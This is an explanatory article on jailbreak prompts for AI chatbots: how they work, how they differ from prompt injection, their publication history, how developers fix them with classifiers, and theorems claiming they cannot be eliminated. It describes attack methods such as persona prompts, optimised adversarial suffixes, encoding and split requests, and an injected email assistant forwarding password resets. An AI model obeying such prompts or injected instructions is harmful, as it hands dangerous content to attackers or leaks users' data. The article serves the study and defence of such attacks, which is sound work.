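# Publishing jailbreak prompts: whether fixing them can end, and which disclosure rules apply

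## What jailbreak prompts are and how they came to be published

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and elicits behaviour its developer meant to prevent. It is usually ordinary text, typed into the same box that every customer uses. Whoever finds one can post it publicly, report it privately to the developer, or keep it to themselves. People have argued over that choice since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and users were trading jailbreaks by the end of that day. Much of the argument borrows from computer security, where people who find software flaws have long faced the same choice. But much of it depends on a factual question: if developers fix every reported prompt, do they eventually run out of prompts to fix?

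### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model is a large language model, a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Developers first train it on text scraped from the internet, including material they would never want a product to repeat. People then compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. Using reinforcement learning, they train the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly. A refusal scores well when the request is for help building a weapon.

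This refusal training changes what the model tends to write but probably removes little of what it could write. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues described it as after-the-fact "repair" of models that can already generate the harmful content. Developers therefore add other safeguards. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues listed input and output filters, along with red-teaming, in which people attack a system with permission so that its developer can train against the weaknesses they find. A filter is often a classifier, a separate model that judges requests or answers and blocks those it classes as harmful. Zou and colleagues seem to have encountered one on the website for Anthropic's model Claude, where many requests produced no answer. That filter did not apply to programmers who used Claude through its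 software interface, so a jailbreak "of Claude" could refer to either of two systems with different protections.

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define a jailbreak prompt p as text that a user adds to a request q, which the model would otherwise refuse, so that the model answers p + q. They attribute its effect to a conflict in training. Developers tune the model to satisfy users but also to turn some users down, and p tips the balance towards the user. Typical examples wrap q in a story, a persona or a claimed research purpose. Where a filter also checks the answer, a jailbreak has to get past both the refusal training and the filter. Because the model's output is probabilistic, a prompt that works on one try may fail on the next.

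Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific behaviour. Definitions of "universal" vary. In a contest that Anthropic held before February 2025, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The software developer Simon Willison, in his posts tagged "jailbreaking" (2026), was disappointed by that requirement, because a technique that drew answers to only some of the questions would still have exposed a gap in the defences.

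### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Much of the debate about publication grew up around a different attack, prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, that turn it against the user's or operator's wishes. Willison recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. His standard example, from a 2023 talk reprinted in his *Prompt injection* series (2025), is an assistant with access to its owner's email. A stranger sends a message telling the assistant to find password-reset emails and forward them, and the assistant does so. The attack is on the application, which has mixed trusted and untrusted text, and Willison's definition of prompt injection requires that mixing.

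The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. This changes the case for publishing, because a user who learns that an email assistant is vulnerable to injection can disconnect it, while people whom a stranger might harm using a jailbroken chatbot have no similar way to protect themselves.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks also require different fixes. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a planted document could make NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents, leak private data through the address of an image. He reported the flaw privately in December. It was still open when he and Willison discussed it in public, and Google deployed a fix on 18 April, according to Willison's posts tagged "promptinjection". A developer can stop this kind of leak by blocking the image from loading, however the model responds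 to the text. This approach doesn't work for a jailbreak, because the harm is in the answer itself.

People who know the field well have confused jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing the terms used interchangeably, and he faulted the US standards agency NIST for classifying jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff (2024), who organised a large prompt-hacking competition, explained that he had shared NIST's view until an online exchange changed his mind. The confusion matters because evidence about one problem may not apply to the other. When OpenAI's head of information security wrote in October 2025 that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem", he was talking about web pages that hijack a browsing assistant, so his statement does not settle whether a company can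 stop its own users from extracting weapons advice.

### A prompt, a technique or a shared weakness

Finders also use "jailbreak" to mean different things. They may mean a single prompt that anyone can paste, a technique (a recipe or program) for producing many prompts, or a weakness that several models share, so that a prompt written for one also works on others the finder never tested.

Yu and colleagues gathered 448 jailbreak prompts from public sources and sorted them into ten patterns. They then built a program in which one language model rewrites failed prompts and tests the results on another. It turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into successful ones. Publishing a technique like this program gives away more than publishing a single prompt, because it lets readers make new prompts, though only if they can run it.

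Researchers now distinguish between finished prompts and the tools that generate them when deciding what to release. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an automated attack. The researchers planned to publish their code and trained models without restriction but withhold the prompts these had produced, reasoning that using a finished prompt takes no skill or computing power. Withholding the prompts keeps them from people who lack the skill or won't make the effort to generate their own, but it does little to stop anyone willing to run the code.

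When models from different companies share a weakness, researchers also have to work out whom to tell, since no single company owns it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, avoids printing prompts or code. It also advises researchers to consider contacting model providers before release, especially when an attack also works on commercial systems whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

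### How publication began, 2022 to 2023

Developers have since replaced the models that early jailbreak prompts targeted, so the success rates from that period don't show how well such prompts work on current models. The period still matters because today's habits of publishing jailbreak prompts began then.

Prompt writers were getting round safety training shortly before ChatGPT was released. Scott Alexander had described on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, how the research group Redwood Research tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. The training made the model reluctant, but clever prompt writers could always get round it. When ChatGPT appeared, people did the same to it in public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected that day's examples in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, partly for fun and partly to argue that if a model has a capability, someone will find a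 way to use it, and no tuning of the output will change that. He also noticed signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

A second, more careful list, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, followed on 5 December 2022. Its compiler retried the circulating methods, mostly on one fixed question about starting a car without its key, and recorded whether each worked. Several still did. One had stopped working in its short form, but a longer version still worked. Another could not be reproduced and was "possibly patched out". The evidence is thin, since one person ran the trials over a few days with no control over what OpenAI changed in between, but it supports both claims in the later dispute, that fixes took effect and that variants survived them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures, filed the list under the heading "Users Bypassed ChatGPT's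 Content Filters with Ease".

The best-known prompt of the period asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Slashdot credited it to a Reddit user in December 2022. Users had the character produce slurs and conspiracy theories, as Vice reported in *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. They also kept rewriting the prompt into new versions. By 2023 people were collecting such prompts on the site Jailbreak Chat, the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, GitHub repositories, and groups on Reddit and Discord. Some of these let visitors vote on prompts, and Yu and colleagues used negative votes to filter out those that probably did not work. The collections helped OpenAI's opponents and, in principle, OpenAI itself, which by March 2023 was adding successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

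Some people published only part of their material. Writers for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, printed bigoted text that they had prompted ChatGPT to produce, to show how easy this was. They put a warning above it, and in one case found the material so offensive that they mostly described it rather than quoting it.

Up to this point jailbreaks had depended on human ingenuity. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published a technique that a computer could carry out. It appends a suffix to the request, a string of tokens that often reads as gibberish, and a program searches for the string. The search aims at the first words of an agreeable answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. For a request q, a suffix s and an agreeing opening y, the program looks for the s that minimises

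L(s) = −log p(y | q, s),

which is to say that it makes the agreeing opening as probable as possible. At each step it estimates from the model's internals which single-token replacements look promising, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. This requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Zou and colleagues optimised their suffixes on such models over 25 harmful requests at once, then tried them on commercial chatbots that they could see only from outside.

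All five models tested were vulnerable to the suffixes, but to different degrees. Over 388 test requests, the share that drew a harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 86.6% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 46.9% on GPT-4. It rose from zero to 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These figures count a success if any one of several suffixes worked. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT figures overstated how well the suffixes carry over to other models, because Vicuna, one of the models used to develop them, had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it.

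Their release decision became a reference point for later work. They showed preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, then released the paper, the code and some example prompts, but left the full prompts out of the paper's discussion. Wang, Zou and colleagues gave the reasons in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides on the work. They argued that a chatbot that says mean things does little harm "at this point", but that autonomous agents built on the same models would be far more dangerous, so they should raise the alarm before companies rushed into building them. On another slide, they answered the question of how to fix the problem with "I don't know" and pointed to ten years of failed attempts in computer vision. Private notice normally gives the developer time to prepare a fix, so it is less useful when nobody knows of one. On the day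 Willison wrote about the paper, he tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT, and it worked.

The argument that the stakes were low could hold only for a limited time. By October 2025 OpenAI had launched a browser in which ChatGPT could act on web pages for its user, roughly the situation the slides warned about. A researcher who cites the 2023 decision as a precedent today needs to estimate the harm again. *All you need to break LLMs* still argues that awareness is valuable "at this point in time", and supports this with the separate claim that one more attack adds only marginal risk to those already public.

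Competitions gathered prompts from many people and published them together. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with $37,500 in prizes, in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. Competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. The organisers then released the prompts as a dataset. The risk was fairly low because the goal was to make a model print a harmless phrase or reveal a planted key. For the same reason, the results are better evidence about overriding an application's instructions than about extracting dangerous knowledge.

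Even after the novelty of ChatGPT wore off, some people regularly posted jailbreaks of new models on social media soon after release. The best known of them is the pseudonymous Pliny the Prompter. Developers now have to expect outsiders to attack a new model in public from its first day.

Mowshowitz published because he thought fixing jailbreak prompts was futile, and Zou and colleagues published because they thought the danger was still small. Someone who agreed with Mowshowitz could also decide not to publish, reasoning that a published prompt would help attackers and teach the developer nothing lasting. This leaves open whether fixing published prompts eventually makes working ones scarce, and whether the answer determines if prompts should be published.

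## How developers fix a reported prompt and how far the fix reaches

Whether working prompts ever become scarce depends partly on how many of them each fix removes. A single-prompt fix stops one reported prompt or its close copies, while a class fix stops a whole family of prompts, including ones nobody has reported. A developer who could make only single-prompt fixes would be unlikely to keep up, because a program like the one Yu and colleagues built can turn failed prompts into working ones without human help. Some class fixes have done well in tests, but class fixes can also produce more false positives (harmless requests that get blocked), and the developer has to decide how many false positives customers will tolerate.

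Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described its own fixes in some detail. The company has an interest in showing that they work, and outsiders have checked only parts of its account.

### Reproducing and judging a report

A developer who receives a report first tries to make the prompt work. Since outputs vary from one try to the next, the thing to measure is a success rate. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that n tries in a row all fail is

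(1 − p)^n.

If a prompt works 5% of the time, an engineer who gives up after twenty tries has about a 36% chance of seeing only failures and wrongly dismissing the report. An engineer checking a repair needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Even a 1% rate gives little protection against a patient attacker, who has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

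The engineer also has to test the same system as the finder, and a finder who talks a chat model out of refusing may not have got past its classifiers. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the company told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate one. Part of the disagreement was over which safeguard a prompt has to get past to count as a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that nearly all language models can be coaxed into continuing after a refusal, and that the separate classifiers against the most dangerous uses stay on when this happens. The researcher could fairly answer that the model had still done what its refusal training was meant to prevent.

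The developer then judges how much harm the answers could do, which depends on how good they are. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the same forbidden questions to a model without refusal training and listed the technical details that recurred in its answers. They scored each jailbroken answer by how many of those details it contained, and for most purposes counted it as a success if it reached half that model's score. A known flaw of this method is that some red-teamers scored well by drawing out very long answers that happened to include many of the listed details, or by rephrasing the question until it was nearly harmless.

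Answer quality matters because many jailbreaks make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks that scramble both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly without them, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A prompt can therefore get past every safeguard and still produce advice that a non-expert couldn't rely on. Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the gap in accuracy between the two jailbreaks, which suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the model's performance.

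According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), how and how soon the company responds to a jailbreak depends on whether it is widely known, how broadly it works, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what a fix would require, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. If public knowledge of a prompt leads Anthropic to fix it sooner, someone who finds one and wants it fixed quickly has some reason to publish it.

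### Filters and refusal training

The narrowest fix is a filter that blocks any request containing the reported wording. It is quick to write but doesn't block prompts that are worded differently. The person who retested ChatGPT jailbreaks in December 2022 saw something similar when one method had stopped working in its short form but still worked in a longer one. A developer can make the filter match a pattern instead of an exact string, but an attacker can usually reword the prompt to avoid the pattern, and a very loose pattern also blocks harmless text.

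The developer can instead add the prompt to the chat model's refusal training, as OpenAI was doing by March 2023. The model may then refuse related prompts too, though nobody can specify in advance which ones. Retraining also changes the model that every customer uses, so the developer has to check that it hasn't become worse at unrelated tasks.

Sharma and colleagues compared refusal training with classifiers on a sample of prompts their red-teamers had written. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a model with it to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The red-teamers had been attacking a system with all of these protections, and had often altered the questions so much that even an unprotected model's answers did not count as harmful. The percentages are therefore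 a poor guide to ordinary attacks, but the difference between 14% and 0.5% is large enough to explain why developers who worry about weapons now put so much work into classifiers.

### Retraining a classifier on a few examples

A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the chat model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this could help a system recover after its developer had seen an attack work. They focused on recovery because they were pessimistic about building a defence that would resist every attack, since attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release.

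The researchers took six known attack methods. In one, a second language model keeps refining a prompt until it succeeds. Others put the request in code, or lead up to it over several turns of conversation. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming requests. For each method, the researchers gave the defence one to a handful of successful examples. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per method, in the same style but aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers called this step "jailbreak proliferation".

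Five defences used this material. One had a language model write text patterns to filter out, another retrained the input classifier, and a third trained a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The other two added text without changing the existing models. One showed the classifier similar past attacks while it judged a request, and the other attached a protective passage to the user's prompt. Peng and colleagues tested all five on fresh uses of the same attacks and on altered versions that were new to the defences, such as ones with a different code or a longer prompt.

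The retrained classifier did best. After training on one example of each attack, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold on the same attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones. The text patterns also cut success on the same attacks more than 15-fold, but were much less effective against the altered ones. The classifier was therefore closer to a class fix and the text patterns to a single-prompt fix, though the difference is one of degree.

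The imitations accounted for most of the fix's reach. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the original examples, repeated to fill out the training set, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. They also adjusted the classifier's threshold to hold the refusal rate steady, and refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. They pointed out that the rise may have been small partly because they trained the classifier on the same kind of everyday chat they later used to count false positives.

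The models and attacks in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can try a prompt on the new classifier, see it fail and change it again. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew the method might design attacks to evade it. The method also needs a first example, from a report or the developer's own monitoring, so the fix comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

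Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's method for fixing reported jailbreaks, which is to sort them by severity, generate many similar ones and retrain the classifier on them. The company aims to finish within days or weeks.

### Constitutional classifiers

Rapid response starts from a known attack. Sharma and colleagues instead trained their classifiers in advance, from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss, which they called a constitution. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the developer creates more by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. One classifier is trained to score requests and another to score answers. The answer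 classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and trains the classifiers again.

Sharma and colleagues reported on two versions. They invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. None of the 113 reports drew adequate answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it unfit to sell. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Red-teamers did not attack this version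 in the study. When Anthropic later let the public test a related system, four people got answers to all eight of its questions.

One of these classifiers judged the request and the other judged the answer, but neither considered the two together, a weakness that more training data was unlikely to fix. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and others who had the model answer in disguised terms that made no sense without the question. Anthropic could have trained the classifiers against each disguise as it appeared, but Cunningham and colleagues instead built an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in light of the question.

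This made the classifiers about 50% more expensive, and most of the later work went into bringing the cost down. The researchers put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one, to check everything and pass on only what looked suspicious. Since a suspicious exchange gets a second check and not a refusal, the cheap classifier can afford to raise many false alarms. In the final system the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chat model has already computed while reading and writing, so it costs almost nothing. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores,

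z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier),

and uses the result to decide whether to block. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack each version in turn, and counted a jailbreak as serious if it drew adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
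| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The classifiers now need much less compute. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

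The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, we would expect an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. This assumes that attempts are independent, which they weren't, since red-teamers learn as they go. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments during the programme. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system during the test. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

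The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. In its summary, Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05% for the final system. But the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

### The safety margin and its price

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company deliberately sets that score low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls the extra range of blocked requests a safety margin.

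A classifier can leave a safety margin by also blocking harmless requests that are close to harmful ones. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly more innocent then unlocks only something harmless, whereas without the margin it would be enough to get a harmful answer. Fable 5's margin includes much of the work of finding software flaws that other models can already find, which Anthropic would prefer to allow. A person who gets Fable 5 to find such a flaw has bypassed the classifier but gained nothing new. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then in this minor category, though it was judging its own product. A universal jailbreak would also unlock the harmful requests beyond the margin.

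The margin mostly inconveniences customers with ordinary questions. In an invented example, a service receives one million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and a new fix raises its classifier's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The classifier now blocks about 5,000 harmless requests a day instead of 1,000, or nearly 1.5 million more a year. If the fix also raises the share of harmful requests caught from 90% to 99%, it stops nine more of them a day and blocks about 440 more harmless requests for each one. That tradeoff might be worthwhile if one of the nine could have led to a biological weapon, but it would be absurd if they were all requests for rude jokes.

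The average rate doesn't show how unevenly false positives are spread across subjects. If 20,000 of the million invented requests are about biology, and all the false positives are among them, the classifier goes from blocking about 5% of harmless biology questions to blocking about 25%. A biology teacher would notice this increase long before it appeared in the company's overall figures.

Small increases also add up. If each fix added 0.02 percentage points to the false-positive rate, twenty fixes would raise the invented service's rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The developer might then stop fixing prompts because customers would not accept more refusals, even though many jailbreak prompts still worked. This isn't inevitable, because a better classifier can catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate, as Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier did.

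A developer can also start with a very wide margin, blocking many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and narrow it later. This is the broadest kind of repair because it restricts what the system may do, and it works against unreported prompts as long as the attacker can't disguise the subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology remained blocked. For its earlier models, Anthropic let customers with a legitimate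 need apply for exemptions from some classifiers, and it checked who they were and how they protected their systems. Such exemptions help some of the people whose legitimate work is blocked, but they also give attackers a reason to steal the exempt accounts.

### Testing the fix and delivering it

Before releasing a fix, the developer needs to run the reported prompt many times, then variants of it, then a large number of harmless requests. The variants should not be in the classifier's training data, or the fix will look better than it is. For this purpose, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques they had kept out of the training data.

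The test also has to cover the whole product. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the classifier flagged the harmful answers one red-teamer obtained, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, so the red-teamer seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed the error, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed it. To count false positives, the researchers ran their final system in a shadow deployment on a month of live traffic, recording what it would have blocked without actually blocking it.

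A fix is easy to deliver when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once the developer replaces the classifier, every customer's next request goes through the new one. Most makers of ordinary software have to wait for users to install an update.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a better version, or a classifier to run alongside the old one, but it cannot make anyone use them, and people who want harmful answers have good reason not to. Companies that offer the model to the public can add their own filters, but these protect only against people who use those companies' services. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* gives a similar reason for guarding the company's own weights, since anyone who obtained them could use the model without its deployment protections. A prompt that works on a downloaded copy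 will keep working for as long as someone has that copy. Asking the finder to stay silent until a fix is ready therefore makes little sense for open-weight models, although silence may still keep the prompt from people who wouldn't have found it themselves.

### How long a fix takes

Developers and outside researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed quickly. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty for AI products and asks people to use the reporting buttons inside the products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Its reason, as quoted by Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to several companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit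 that tests models for their developers. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Peng and colleagues' experiment supports the reply, at least for attacks that resemble the examples. Anthropic's stated repair times are also compatible with Google's view. In its safeguards report, the company says that it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need new defences and take weeks or months. The June 2026 classifier update for Fable 5 took less than three weeks. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms on routine coding. The move to exchange classifiers was a larger job because it meant redesigning the system. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, reviewers can raise the rating when no fix is in sight.

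Google may be thinking of a model that reliably declines harmful requests however people phrase them, which no developer has achieved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument requires only a fix good enough that publishing the reported technique would do little harm, which is much easier to achieve. They are more persuasive on that narrower question, because a developer can acknowledge a report and retrain a classifier without a permanent solution.

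Typical repair times are harder to establish, because Anthropic's ranges are its own estimates and Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for someone to publish figures. In Gleave's experience, the companies listen to reports but set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. A finder who agrees to wait for a fix may therefore not know whether the wait will be ten days or several months.

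## Arguments that working prompts can never run out

A developer who fixed every reported prompt within ten days might still never finish. On the day ChatGPT came out, Mowshowitz argued that no tuning of the output would keep people from using a capability the model has. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to prove claims of this kind. Most of their theorems show that, under certain conditions, there must be at least one working prompt, or one model that a filter cannot protect. One proof makes such prompts easy to produce, but only for a model that the researchers designed for the proof. None of the theorems shows how hard it would be to find a working prompt for a particular commercial model, which matters more to a developer deciding whether fixes are worth making.

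### The number of possible wordings

The simplest argument is that a prompt can be worded in too many ways to block them one by one. If a jailbreak prompt has 20 places where its writer could choose among three equally good phrases, it has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible versions. Blocking a million of them individually would remove about 0.03%. Real prompts can also differ in language, order and story, so the true number is far larger.

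This is a good argument against filters that block exact wordings, but it assumes that developers have to list every wording they block. A classifier that recognises what the 3.5 billion versions have in common can block them all, just as one rule can exclude every even number. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a proposal for a jailbreak defence, argues more carefully that attacks vary so much on the surface that a detector trained on a limited range of them will struggle to cover the rest, and that training it to cover more may make it refuse more harmless requests. The size of that increase has to be measured by experiment, and in Peng and colleagues' test the retrained classifier generalised well while refusals rose only slightly.

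The number of working prompts also doesn't show how much a partial fix helps. Suppose all 3.5 billion versions worked at first, and a class fix stops 99.9% of them. About 3.5 million still work, which is more than anyone could ever report, but a person trying versions at random now needs about 1,000 tries to find one that works, instead of one.

### A model as a mixture of behaviours

A more ambitious argument applies to the model itself. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treated a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and an ill-behaved one:

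P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P is the probability the model gives to each possible text. It is a mixture of a well-behaved component, P₊, and an ill-behaved one, P₋. The weight α is the share of P₋ before anyone has typed a prompt. The idea is that a model learns from many sources, some of them nasty, and that a well-trained model has a very small α.

Wolf and colleagues gave every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and measured a model's behaviour by the average score of the sentence it would write next. They assumed that the component P₋ stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. They also assumed that P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable, in the sense that in text P₋ produces, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ averages more than some positive number β.

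Under these assumptions they proved that if α is above zero, then for any ε > 0, however small, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt need be no longer than

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. In words, if the model contains a distinct bad component at all, some prompt will make it behave almost as badly as that component, and the prompt can be short.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which writer the model should continue. The odds of P₋ against P₊ start at α/(1 − α), and each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies them by roughly e^β, which soon makes up for a small starting value. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α might lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. That range for log 1/α puts α between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives prompt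 lengths from just over one sentence to just under seven.

Under this result, a developer gains little from fixes that only make bad behaviour rarer. Making P₋ a million times rarer adds 13.8/β sentences to the prompt length given by the formula, which is fewer than three when β is 5. The theorem also applies to each retrained model, as long as its assumptions still hold. Refusal training may even help the attacker in one respect, since β was about five times smaller in a model that had not been through it. Wolf and colleagues conjectured that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour.

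Other common protections mean a working prompt has to be longer, but they don't rule one out. If the developer starts every conversation with a fixed instruction to behave well, the length in the theorem grows in proportion to the length of that instruction. The model's own refusals count as well-behaved text and lower the odds of bad behavior, so the user has to supply more text in total. If the developer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt needs another (log n)/β sentences, or about one sentence for 100 answers and a β of 5.

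Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory using a copy of the model trained to behave badly in its place. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chat model, lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, and a standard protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours they tested were agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Giving correct instructions for a weapon is much harder than writing one disagreeable sentence, because it would take many sentences and considerable accuracy.

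The assumptions are also harder to meet than they look. The theorem needs a component that stays bad under every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest of the model, and whether a given commercial model contains one is an empirical question. It is not enough that any model can be split on paper into a better and a worse part, or that language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The theorem also covers only models with frozen weights and no separate classifier, so it does not apply to a system that blocks the prompt or stops the answer partway. Wolf and colleagues suggested that limiting prompt length might help in theory, but a limit of six sentences would make most products useless. Their other suggestion, steering the model's internal computations while it runs, seems more practical.

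### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) raised a separate objection to classifiers in *LLM Censorship*, asking whether any program can reliably judge text by its meaning. They started from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can read any program and decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. A filter that has to decide whether code is malicious seems to be attempting this. But the theorem concerns ideal machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that it does not strictly apply to real computers. Virus scanners face the same difficulty, and people still find them useful.

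To cover real systems, whose answers have a maximum length, the researchers proved a theorem of their own. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, and that the user can decode the result. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden, since the user ends up with the same information. If Σⁿ is the set of all outputs up to length n, and P is now the set of outputs the filter permits, then

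P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

The filter has to forbid everything or permit everything. Suppose it permits some text x and forbids some text y. Some reversible code turns y into x, and a filter that checks only x cannot determine whether x is y in code. It therefore has to forbid x as well, which contradicts the assumption that it permits x.

The proof is short because it requires the filter to be certain that an output is harmless. A soup recipe could in principle be weapon instructions in code, and by the theorem's standard that possibility is enough to forbid it. But the code that turned those instructions into that recipe would have to contain much of the information in the instructions, and a user who could write it out would hardly need the model. Glukhov and colleagues partly conceded this. Attackers often don't know in advance which outputs a filter permits, so they would have to use a general-purpose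 code. Its output usually looks nothing like a soup recipe, and a filter can refuse text that it cannot read, though it will also refuse some harmless text.

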